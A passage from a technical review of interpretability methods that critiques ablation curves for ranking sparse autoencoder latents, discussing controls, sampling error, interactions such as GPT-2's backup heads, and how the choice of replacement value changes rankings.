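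Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, studied the same choice by searching for the best possible orders. They proved that finding the order with the best highest-first area is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, but a greedy search succeeds when contributions add. Their search starts from some order and repeatedly tries swapping two image patches. To check the result, they separately found the most damaging set of each size, which no single order can beat. With 16 patches, the gap between the order they found and these sets was almost invisible, so the best sets were close to nested in that test.

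With 49 patches and a ResNet-18 classifier, Wang and Wang's search for the best order reached a combined score of about 32 to 34, depending on what replaced the missing patches. The best of eight common methods reached only 16 to 17, so a method can outscore the others and still be far from the best order. Wang and Wang also found that removing certain unimportant patches first could make the classifier substantially more confident, so even an excellent lowest-first order may not produce a steadily falling curve. They prefer lowest-first removal because highest-first removal gives high scores to orders that make the classifier fail after a few unnatural edits, whether or not the removed patches carried useful information.

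### Controls and sampling error

The simplest control is a batch of random orders of the same latents, large enough to show the spread as well as the average. Latents that are active on the same tokens are a fairer choice than latents drawn from the whole dictionary, which are probably inactive. Removing an inactive latent does nothing, so almost any score looks good in comparison. The reversed order is another useful control, because if it damages the output about as quickly as the original order, the ranking carries little information about damage. Both controls test the ranking as a whole and can't confirm fine distinctions, because swapping two neighbours changes the curve at only one point.

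A matched control addresses a more specific objection, for example that ablating a set of latents does damage only because the set is large or very active. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of five language models draws on the same latents as their direct answers, and whether those shared latents drive the answers. They ablated the shared latents and measured the drop in the answer's probability. As controls, they ablated equally many active latents that were not shared, chosen either at random or to match the size of the edit. Ablating the shared latents had large effects, while the controls had effects close to zero.

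Ablating the same number of latents with the largest activations did slightly more damage than ablating the shared ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that being shared matters about as much as activation size. But a ranking by activation size alone would have found an equally damaging set, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations well. If the shared set contains most of the strongly active latents, few of the remaining latents may be good matches for edit size. The error bars in this comparison show variation between layers, so they don't measure how much the result would change with new prompts.

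Variation between prompts determines how finely anyone can rank. To compare two latents, one can ablate each of them on the same $P$ prompts and take the difference in damage on every prompt. If these differences have mean $\bar\delta$ and standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

$$\bar\delta \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{P}}$$

Suppose two latents' effects differ by 0.01 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. A 95% confidence interval for the average difference then needs about 1,500 prompts to exclude zero half the time. A ranking of 10,000 latents also contains 9,999 neighbouring pairs. If none of the pairs truly differed, about 500 would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level.

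For most dictionaries it is more honest to rank latents in tiers, such as the top 10, the next 40 and the rest, and to treat latents within a tier as tied until the data separate them. Ablation curves suit this weaker claim because a curve measured only at tier boundaries shows no more detail than the tiered ranking does.

### Comparing latents in matched pairs

Matched controls work for single latents as well as sets. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) predict a latent's effects from the model's weights alone. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns final activations into logits to list the tokens the latent should promote. They flag a latent as "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens dominate the list.

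To test the prediction, they sampled 100 flagged latents at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each one with a latent from the same layer that failed all three criteria, had a decoder norm within 5%, and was active on the same prompt at the same position. They then zero-ablated each latent separately and measured the change in the logit of the flagged latent's top token:

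| Measure, by layer | Flagged latents | Matched latents |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in the token's logit | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Median KL divergence | 0.02 to 0.38 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

The flagged latent had the larger effect on the logit in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The lowest rate came from only 51 pairs, but its 95% interval of roughly 77–94% is far above the 50% expected by chance.

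The logit comparison favours the flagged latents, because there is no particular reason to expect the matched latent to affect that token. KL divergence is fairer because it covers the whole vocabulary, and the gap is still large on that measure. A more serious weakness is that the edit's size, $f_a \|d_a\|$, depends on activation as well as decoder norm, and Liu and Deng describe no matching on the activation $f_a$. They tested each flagged latent where its activation peaks, but the matched latent only had to be active there. The flagged latents may therefore have received much larger edits, which matching on the product would prevent.

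Liu and Deng ran the same kind of test on latents whose weights suggest a role in the next layer's attention. Some should affect which tokens one attention head attends to, and removing them changed that head's attention more than removing their partners did in 93–100% of pairs. Others should attract attention from later tokens, and removing them had a larger effect than removing their partners in 88–98% of pairs.

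These experiments compare flagged latents with unflagged ones, so they don't test a ranking. The design could easily be adapted to test one by pairing latents a fixed number of places apart, matching them on edit size, and counting how often the higher-ranked one does more damage. If this happens in close to 50% of pairs 20 places apart and 80% of pairs 500 places apart, the ranking can support broad tiers but not individual positions.

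### SCALAR: an area that compares dictionaries

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) used degradation curves to find which kinds of SAE have fewer important connections between layers, rather than to check a ranking. They took pairs of SAEs at different points in a small language model and scored every connection from an upstream latent to a downstream one with integrated gradients. They kept the top $n$ connections, cut the rest, and measured the KL divergence from the original model. The area under the curve is the SCALAR score, and a lower score should mean that fewer connections are needed to approximate the original model's output.

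Here the scoring method stays fixed and the dictionary changes, so the area is used to compare dictionaries. This comparison has the same problem that Edin and colleagues found with comparisons between models. A lower area could mean that a dictionary's connections are sparser or that integrated gradients ranks them better. Fillingham and colleagues recomputed the scores on new random samples of data and got almost identical values, which rules out sampling noise as a major problem, but the ranking could still be better for some dictionaries than for others.

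The area also gives little information about the top of the ranking. A standard pair of SAEs in the small model has 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible connections, and the area weights them all equally, so the first 1,024 take up 0.4% of the axis.

The choice of dictionary can also depend on whether we compare areas or relative scores, which divide the area by the number of possible connections. Fillingham and colleagues propose a "staircase" design, in which later SAEs reuse latents from earlier ones and so have many more possible connections. Across the last transformer block, the staircase pair's area was 126% larger than the standard pair's, but its relative score was 89% better because it had 20 times as many possible connections. They acknowledge that adding inactive latents can inflate the relative score.

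The other choice is the baseline. A cut-down circuit differs from the original model in two ways: it lacks some connections, and it runs on SAE reconstructions. In an appendix, Fillingham and colleagues instead measure divergence from a model that runs on the same reconstructions with every connection in place. The table compares standard TopK SAEs with Jacobian SAEs, whose training penalises strong connections, at the best penalty tested for each layer and baseline. Areas are in thousands, and lower is better:

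| Layer | TopK, original model | Jacobian, original model | TopK, reconstruction | Jacobian, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 156.9 | 141.6 | 102.7 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 134.7 | 153.6 | 38.6 | 56.3 |

Changing the baseline reverses the ranking at layer 0 and turns a 10% advantage at layer 2 into an elevenfold one. The Jacobian SAE with the strongest penalty does best at layer 2 when measured against the reconstruction, but its area against the original model is 402.7, more than twice that of the TopK SAE. Its connections may well be sparse, but the latents they connect reproduce the model badly.

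### Chronos: 392 harmful ablations and a flat curve

The choice of baseline may also explain a puzzling result from a forecasting model. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained SAEs on Chronos-T5-Large, which predicts how a series of numbers will continue. The output measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error score for probabilistic forecasts, so higher is worse. Mishra ablated latents at three encoder blocks, first one at a time and then cumulatively in order of decoder norm. All 392 single ablations made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that every tested latent is causally relevant. The cumulative results look very different from block to block:

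| Encoder block | Latents | Single effect, mean (s.d.) | Largest single effect | Error with 1 removed | Error with all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 (5.12) | 26.32 | 7.05 | 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 (6.95) | 38.61 | 2.61 | 25.32 |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 (2.07) | 11.65 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 (0.03) | 2.44 | 3.59 | 3.58 |

At block 23, removing 64 latents together gave a lower error than removing one, although removing any of them alone increased the error. Mishra suggests that the block contains latents useful for other kinds of data, so removing them adapts the model to the electricity-transformer test data. That could explain an improvement, but not why removing each latent alone increases the error.

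A simpler explanation is that most of the measured harm came from the SAE's reconstruction error. Mishra sets a latent to zero, decodes the remaining latents and puts the result back into the model, but does not mention adding the reconstruction error back. Without that step, every ablated run would contain the error, while the unmodified comparison run would not. If the error alone raises CRPS by about 2.4, ablating any one latent will appear to raise it by about that much, even if the latent has no effect.

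The larger run fits this explanation closely. Its 200 single effects are almost identical, and subtracting their average from the first point of the cumulative curve gives an error of about 1.2 for the intact model. Removing one latent therefore raises the error by about 2.4 points, and the increase stays at about that level until all 200 are removed.

The apparent improvement in the smaller run probably has a similar cause. The cumulative curve starts with one latent already removed, so the drop in error from 3.62 to 2.73 doesn't show an improvement over the unmodified model. At block 11, the error with one latent removed was 2.61, and the unmodified model's error must have been lower because removing any one latent increased the error. If the runs at the two blocks used the same test data, the final error of 2.73 at block 23 was higher than the unmodified model's.

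Removing the latents together clearly did damage at blocks 5 and 11. Reconstruction error can't explain the steep curves there, because every point includes it. But without random orders for comparison, the curves don't show that decoder norm ranks latents any better than chance. The single effects are also hard to reconcile with the joint ones. Removing one latent at block 11 apparently did 38.61 points of damage alone, yet the total error after removing all 64 was only 25.32. Either the other removals partly undid the damage or the single measurement was very noisy. Noise is plausible, since the smaller runs used 256 stretches of data with four sampled forecasts each, and Mishra describes those runs' results as statistically limited. At block 23, the larger run had eight times as many forecasts, and the standard deviation of the single effects fell from 2.07 to 0.03.

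The missing measurement is the error with the SAE in place and no latent removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses that baseline so that its two runs differ only in whether the latent is present. Adding the reconstruction error back to every ablated activation would also work. If the reconstruction alone gives an error near 3.6 in the larger Chronos run, the 200 latents have almost no effect, and the claim that all of them matter loses its support. If it gives an error near 1.2, removing the latents causes the damage, and the flat curve means that removing any one of them is as bad as removing all 200.

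## When latents back each other up or depend on each other

The toy models show how the inference from curve to ranking can fail when effects don't add, but not how often effects fail to add in real networks. In measurements so far, some attention heads back each other up strongly and latents in a model of cell biology appear to overlap, but small groups of latents in language models have nearly additive effects.

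### How a joint effect splits into interactions

Suppose removing latent A alone does 2 points of damage, removing B alone does 3, and removing both does 9. The extra 4 points are the interaction between A and B. With three latents, one adds up the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions, and the three-way interaction is the difference between the joint damage and that total. Continuing in this way splits the damage from removing any set $S$ exactly:

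$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,\Delta(A)$$

For a single latent, $I$ is just the single-ablation effect. The earlier "or" and "and" models, where A and B together supply 10 points, split like this:

| Term | Either one suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 10 |
| B alone | 0 | 10 |
| Interaction of A and B | +10 | −10 |
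| Damage from removing both | 10 | 10 |

A positive interaction means that each latent can partly or fully make up for the loss of the other, so removing both does more damage than the sum of their single effects. A negative interaction means that their effects overlap, because removing one already does some of the damage that removing the other would do. Testing pairs is not always enough. If any one of three latents can supply the 10 points on its own, all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero, and the 10 points appear only in the three-way term.

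Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this decomposition to show what happens to one component's effect once others have gone. The marginal effect of $a$ after removing $S$ is its single effect plus every interaction that links it to members of $S$:

$$\Delta(a \mid S) = \Delta(\{a\}) + \sum_{b \in S} I(\{a,b\}) + \sum_{\{b,c\} \subseteq S} I(\{a,b,c\}) + \cdots$$

Each step of a degradation curve is a marginal effect of this kind. The 50th step includes the latent's single effect, 49 pairwise interactions, 1,176 three-way interactions and many more higher-order ones. The step is close to the latent's single effect if the interactions are small, but otherwise it depends on which 49 latents the ranking put first.

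### Backup heads in GPT-2

The clearest measurements of large interactions come from attention heads rather than latents. GPT-2-small, a language model with 144 heads, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, known as name movers, are largely responsible for writing the right name to the output. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that other heads take over when researchers disable these three. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same pattern as the "Hydra effect". Researchers now usually call it self-repair.

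Gong and colleagues measured it again, using the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This margin averages 2.57 in the intact model. They removed the name movers, the eight heads that earlier work had identified as their backups, or both:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

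Ablation effects look roughly additive within the name movers and within the backups. But when both groups are ablated together, the joint effect is almost twice the sum of their separate effects, so checking additivity only within each group would miss the discrepancy.

The order of removal changes how much damage is attributed to each head, but not the total. Removing the name movers first causes an average of 0.09 points of damage per head, and removing the backups afterwards causes 0.13 per head. On a curve, the backups would look more important than the heads they replace. Removing the backups first causes only 0.04 per head, and removing the name movers afterwards causes 0.33 per head.

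The backup heads account for only part of the repair. In the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the margin, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. After the name movers are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups recover about 1.1 points of the lost margin, and the other heads recover about 1.2, mostly because as a group they no longer reduce it.

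Some of this shift could come from the model's normalisation step, which rescales whatever remains in the residual stream. Gong and colleagues checked this by holding the normalisation fixed, and about 80% of the growth in the backups' effects remained. In a separate test, they removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their original values. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased output does help maintain the margin.

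### Backups that look irrelevant

In this circuit the backups do a little even when nothing is missing. A backup that did nothing until needed would be much harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can look identical to an irrelevant one in the intact model. Their construction is short. Let $q$ be 1 while the main component is present and 0 after its removal, let $b$ be the activation of the backup, and let the output be

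$$y = y_0 + \big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w$$

A third component, $n$, has the same activation as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, the backup doesn't affect the output either, so both components have a gradient of zero and a single-ablation effect of zero. After the main component is removed, removing the backup has an effect of the full $w$, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

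The argument applies to any unit, including latents. Any influence score that depends only on a latent's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must give the two components the same rank. If that rank is low, a curve that covers only the first few hundred removals doesn't include the backup.

To find the backups in GPT-2-small, Gong and colleagues measured the size of each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked heads by how much it grew. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Their ranking scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best conventional method, a refined form of attribution patching on the intact model, and 0.603 for the single-ablation effect. The result depended on removing the name movers, since the AUC averaged about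 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads matched for damage and depth.

However, only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are known backups, and the ranking placed just four of them in its top eight. The proof also covers only scores that examine one unit at a time, so the intact model can still provide useful information when heads are compared. Ranking heads by how closely their output size followed that of the name movers, with nothing removed, gave an AUC of 0.93. Across four groups of heads, three of which served other roles, the growth in a head's effect was a much weaker guide. Its rank correlation with the repair each head actually provided averaged only 0.12.

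The experiment shows that a trained language model can contain strong backups, and that tests on single units can miss them. But none of this measures self-repair among SAE latents, so it doesn't show how common backups are among them. A single head writes in many directions that an SAE would split among many latents.

### Sixteen latents at one site

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested additivity on latents directly. They used three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six tasks, including subject–verb agreement and factual recall, for a total of 18 settings. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token position. They then removed random subsets of these, using a coin flip for each latent, and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction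 error.

They ran 384 subsets per prompt, used 256 of them to fit a model of the output and kept 128 for testing. The additive model has a constant and one coefficient per latent, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise model adds one coefficient for each of the 120 pairs. Their residual measure, SAR, is the share of the variation between subsets that a model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\text{variance left by the best model with interactions up to order } r}{\text{total variance across subsets}}$$

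With fair coin flips, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions of all orders. In the earlier "or" model, it is 6.25/21, or 0.30. The "and" model gives the same value because the measure squares the interactions, which removes their sign. It therefore shows how much latents interact, but not whether they cover for each other or overlap.

In the 18 settings, the median estimates of $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive models explained roughly 92–98% of the variance. They also put the test subsets in nearly the right order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, averaged 0.978. Adding pairwise terms raised the average to 0.996, with gains in every setting. The extra coefficients alone don't explain these gains, because when Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairs with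 120 randomly chosen triples, the typical result was worse than the pairwise model's in all 18 settings.

This is good evidence that a handful of strongly active latents contribute almost additively, but weaker evidence about their individual ranks. The rank correlation is computed across subsets, and subsets that keep many important latents are easy to tell from subsets that keep few. Even in the "or" model, where A and B back each other up completely, the best additive model orders the eight subsets with a rank correlation of 0.81. One pair of backups among 16 latents would barely lower the correlation if the other 14 caused most of the variation.

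With fair coin flips, the best-fitting additive coefficient for a latent is its Banzhaf value, not its single-ablation effect. In the "or" model, A and B therefore get coefficients of 5 each, although their single-ablation effects are zero. The experiment shows that some set of individual scores predicts joint removals well, but not that adding up effects measured in the intact model would do equally well.

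### Whether the SAE's directions deserve the credit

Near-additivity might have nothing to do with the SAE, because any way of dividing the activation would give additive effects if the rest of the network responded almost linearly to small edits. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the 16 latents with random rotations of them. Each rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures that span the same subspace and have the same sum. Removing none or all of the mixtures therefore leaves the model in the same state as removing none or all of the latents, and only the intermediate states differ.

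The SAE's latents had a lower median residual than the rotations in all 18 settings. The difference was large for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 against 0.120) but negligible in a few settings, such as number comparison in the same model (0.0646 against 0.0656). The rotations leave the average edit and the spread of edits around it unchanged, so the difference doesn't come from larger edits. The SAE finds directions whose effects combine more simply than those of arbitrary directions, but how much more simply depends heavily on the task.

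Additivity also depends on the layer. On name copying in Mistral-7B, the additive residual was 0.177 at layer 8 and 0.020 at layer 24, the layer used in the main comparison. The late layer had the lower residual in eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer. Rotated directions usually showed the same trend, so some of the improvement comes from having little computation left after a late layer, which fits what Fel and colleagues found in image classifiers. A result from a late layer therefore doesn't show that effects are additive at an early one.

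### Sixteen latents in sixteen layers

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues took 16 latents from 16 different layers of Llama-3.1 8B and steered with them, adding each latent's direction to the activation at its own layer. The output was the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They tried 1,024 combinations, half for fitting and half for testing. Additivity was far less accurate here:

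| | Removal at one layer | Steering across 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Additive residual | 0.015 to 0.082 | 0.642 |
| Rank fidelity, additive model | 0.978 | 0.587 |
| Rank fidelity, pairwise model | 0.996 | 0.779 |

The drop may come from the spread across layers, since a change at an early layer can alter what a later one does, but the experiment also differed in other ways. It added directions instead of removing what was already there. It also measured accuracy, which jumps when an answer flips, while the removal experiments used logits, which change smoothly. Results varied greatly between subjects, with an additive rank fidelity of 0.87 for engineering questions and 0.31 for physics. For law, adding pairwise terms made the predictions worse, probably because 137 coefficients were too many for the data. The experiment shows that near-additivity can disappear under other conditions, but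 not which condition is responsible.

### Overlap in a single-cell model

There is some evidence on removal across layers from outside language. Geneformer is a transformer that reads the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed related latents singly, in pairs and in threes, and measured how the activations of latents in the last layer changed. The redundancy ratio divides the joint effect by the sum of the single effects, so additivity gives 1:

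$$R_{AB} = \frac{|d_{AB}|}{|d_A| + |d_B|}$$

The median for 20 pairs from the same biological pathway was 0.74. For seven triplets from the same pathway, the mean was 0.59, and one triplet that mixed two pathways gave 0.56. Joint effects were smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 94.1% of the 5,000 cases that Kendiukhov examined across the triplets, and larger in 0.14%. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and contains no gates that need several latents at once.

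The second conclusion doesn't follow, and the first depends on what "redundant" means. If latents carried spare copies and could replace each other, removing one would have little effect and the ratio would be above 1, as it is for GPT-2's name movers and backups. A ratio below 1 is expected when a computation needs both latents, as in the "and" model, where it is 10/20, or 0.5. The same is true of a chain in which an early latent acts only by switching on a later one, because removing either breaks the chain and removing the other as well changes nothing. Each triplet had latents from layers 0, 5 and 11, so chains are a plausible explanation.

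There is also a problem with the units. The $d$ in the ratio is Cohen's $d$, and Kendiukhov's companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), defines it as the average change in a latent's activation divided by a standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the change across cells, $d$ doesn't add even when the underlying changes do. Suppose that two latents cause equal and independent changes, each with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Removing both gives a mean of $2m$ but a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so

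$$R_{AB} = \frac{2m/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}{2m/s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

For three latents the ratio is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. The reported values of 0.74 and 0.59 are close to what perfectly additive changes would produce.

The mixed triplet also hints that shared information doesn't explain the low ratios, though it's only one triplet. If latents from one pathway overlapped because they carried the same information, latents from two pathways should overlap less and have a higher ratio, but the mixed triplet's ratio was lower than the average for the others. Kendiukhov also reports that removing a third latent after the first two added little, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184. Standardising shrinks those numbers too, since the third of three equal and independent effects adds only about a third as much to $d$ as the first. The Geneformer results are therefore weak evidence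 for overlap until the same ratios are calculated from the raw changes, which would settle the matter.

### From sixteen latents to hundreds

The result from Ma and colleagues is the most relevant to ablation curves, because they removed latents from language models and kept the error term fixed. Additivity is a reasonable working assumption when a curve is made by removing a dozen latents at one late layer. Many curves involve removing far more latents, and small interactions can accumulate.

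For example, suppose that removing any one of 200 latents alone does 1 point of damage, and that every pair overlaps slightly, with an interaction of −0.005. Sixteen latents contain 120 pairs, so removing them does 15.4 points of damage, close to the 16 that an additive model predicts. But 200 latents contain 19,900 pairs, so removing them all does 100.5 points of damage instead of 200. The damage added by each removal falls from 1 point for the first latent to 0.005 for the last.

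All 200 latents are equally important by any measure that treats interchangeable latents alike, and every order gives the same curve. That curve is steep at first and then levels off, as it would if the ranking had put the important latents first. An overlap too small to notice among 16 latents is enough to produce this shape.

Real interactions won't be this uniform, and positive and negative ones may partly offset each other. The number of latents that can interact at a single site is also limited. Kendiukhov's SAEs, for example, allow 32 active latents per token, so 16 would be half of them. But curves often cover many layers and positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counted more than 10,000 latents with a nonzero score on one example, and nobody has measured additivity near that scale.

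When Ma and colleagues increased the number of latents from 6 to 20 at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, the additive residual rose from 0.046 to 0.087 on number comparison, from 0.055 to 0.069 on the task with Mary and John, and from 0.021 to 0.032 on copying. This trend is mildly discouraging, although the residuals are still small. Results for at most 20 latents are a poor basis for predicting the residual at 500.

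### Why a curve can rise again

A curve can also depart from the expected shape without interactions, because some components push against the model's answer and removing them helps. In GPT-2-small, Gong and colleagues found that removing three randomly chosen heads raised the margin by 0.15 on average.

A correct ranking by signed effect puts latents with negative effects last, so the curve rises at the end. If the score ignores the sign, the curve can rise in the middle instead. Suppose three latents have additive effects of 5, −4 and 3, so the intact output is 4. If importance means the size of the effect, the correct ranking is by absolute size. Removing the latents in that order gives outputs of −1, 3 and 0, so the curve rises in the middle even though the ranking is correct.

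A curve can also rise because two latents cancel each other, even if neither opposes the answer. If removing either one alone does 5 points of damage but removing both does none, their interaction is −10. The curve drops by 5 after the first removal and returns to its starting value after the second, because each latent was needed only to balance the other.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found latents whose large single effects seem to come from this kind of balance. In many language models, a few coordinates of the activation take enormous values on certain tokens. As a result, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the activations in the middle of GPT-2. An SAE can rebuild this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose sideways components cancel. For example, a latent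 pointing north-east and one pointing south-east can together push east. Removing the north-east latent weakens the eastward push and leaves an unwanted push to the south.

To find out which of these changes does the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways component of each of the 50 latents with the largest single-ablation effects, leaving the dominant direction intact. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent. Most of the measured importance came from upsetting the balance, so the single-ablation effects can't be read as separate contributions. Removing the entire group could still do harm, because that would also delete the dominant direction, which the model uses.

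These latents can fill the top of a ranking. In GPT-2, removing each of the top 50 latents raised the loss by an average of 0.097. After Delisle and Tan excluded every latent noticeably aligned with the dominant direction, the average for the new top 50 was 0.013. Most of the original top 50 also depended on the random start of training. When Delisle and Tan trained a second SAE from a different start, 47 of the 50 had no close match in it, because the new SAE had split the same direction differently. The problem varies with the model and the type of SAE. In two Gemma-2 models, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred. In GPT-2, a penalty on activation size during training raised the share that recurred from 6% to 95%.

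Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that latents active on a large share of tokens also tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. Together, the two latents in a pair reconstruct one line in the residual stream. If both are active on the same token, they partly cancel, so removing the second can undo some of the effect of removing the first. If they are active on different tokens, they don't interact on those tokens, but removing them can push the output in opposite ways on different prompts.

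A component can oppose the answer at one point on the curve and support it at another. As a group, GPT-2's other 133 heads pushed against the right name while the name movers were present, and towards it once the name movers had been removed. Removing one of those heads early might therefore help the model, while removing it late might hurt. When a curve rises at some latent, removing that latent alone from the intact model helps explain the rise. If the output rises then too, the latent was opposing the answer from the start. If the output falls, the rise on the curve came from an interaction with something already removed.

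## What replaces a removed latent and which output is measured

A degradation curve can mislead even when latents don't interact, because the effect of removing a latent depends on what replaces it. Ablation has to set the latent to some value, even if only zero, and later layers process that value like any other input. The replacement can therefore have effects of its own, but inferring a ranking from the curve requires assuming that ablation removes the latent's contribution and disturbs nothing else.

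### What each replacement deletes

A latent's activation is the sum of its average over the prompts, $\mu_a$, and a part that varies from prompt to prompt, $f_a - \mu_a$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero ablation and mean ablation give different results. Zero ablation deletes both parts, whereas mean ablation deletes only the varying part. Resample ablation replaces the varying part with the one from another prompt.

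A linear model shows how much this can matter. If the output is $\sum_a w_a f_a$ plus a constant, replacing $f_a$ with $r_a$ lowers it by $w_a(f_a - r_a)$. Averaged over prompts, the drop is $w_a\mu_a$ under zero ablation. Under mean or resample ablation it is exactly zero for every latent, so a curve of the average output would be flat whatever the ranking. To get a usable score, one has to average the size of the change, for example its square. With $\sigma_a^2$ for the variance of the activation, this gives:

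| Replacement | Mean squared change | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $w_a^2(\mu_a^2 + \sigma_a^2)$ | 100 | 8 |
| Mean | $w_a^2\sigma_a^2$ | 0 | 4 |
| Resample | $2w_a^2\sigma_a^2$ | 0 | 8 |

Both latents in the example have a weight of 1. Latent A has an activation of 10 on every prompt, while B has an activation of 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the rest. A ranks first under zero ablation and last under the other two kinds of ablation. Both rankings are valid, because A supplies most of the output but only B carries information about which prompt the model was given.

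SAE latents are usually sparse, which limits the difference between zero and mean ablation. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction $q$ of tokens and has the same activation whenever it is active. Its mean squared effect under mean ablation is then $1-q$ times its effect under zero ablation. The two effects differ by 1% for a latent active on 1% of tokens, and tenfold for one active on 90%. However, $q$ depends on the tokens used in the experiment. A latent for the format of a question may be rare in ordinary text but active in every prompt of a task.

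The average effect of mean ablation can differ from zero in a nonlinear network, but in the gradient estimate that Guo and colleagues use, it comes entirely from the covariance between activation and gradient. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because, in preliminary tests, the feasible versions of mean ablation often hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

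### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that such choices can change the verdict on a whole circuit. They identified six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, such as heads, neurons or latents
- whether to change a unit's output for all later layers, along a single connection or along a whole path through the model
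- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a run on an altered prompt
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John with the right name. Its discoverers had mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole units gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in one version. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Calculating the mean over more prompts raised the score.

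Replacement activations can supply a wrong answer as well as remove the right one. Miller and colleagues had Pythia-2.8B identify whether an athlete played football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from chance. When they used resample ablation instead, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

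Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three search algorithms based on resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by resampling too.

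Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the ablation and the output measure are specified. For the sentences about Mary and John, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name the model picks. A ranking of latents also depends on the choice of ablation and output measure.

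Later results suggest that the choice of replacement matters less for large effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the accuracy lost when the same circuits are zero-ablated and mean-ablated. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two losses correlated at 0.97. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how the neurons were scored. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 ranked first among 24 groups of components whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt, although the size of the effects varied.

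Those comparisons concern large groups, and results for single units are less stable. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for GPT-2's backup heads with different replacements. Ranking heads by single-ablation effect gave an AUC of 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means. AUC depends only on the order of the heads, so changing the replacement must have changed the ranking.

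### Optimal ablation

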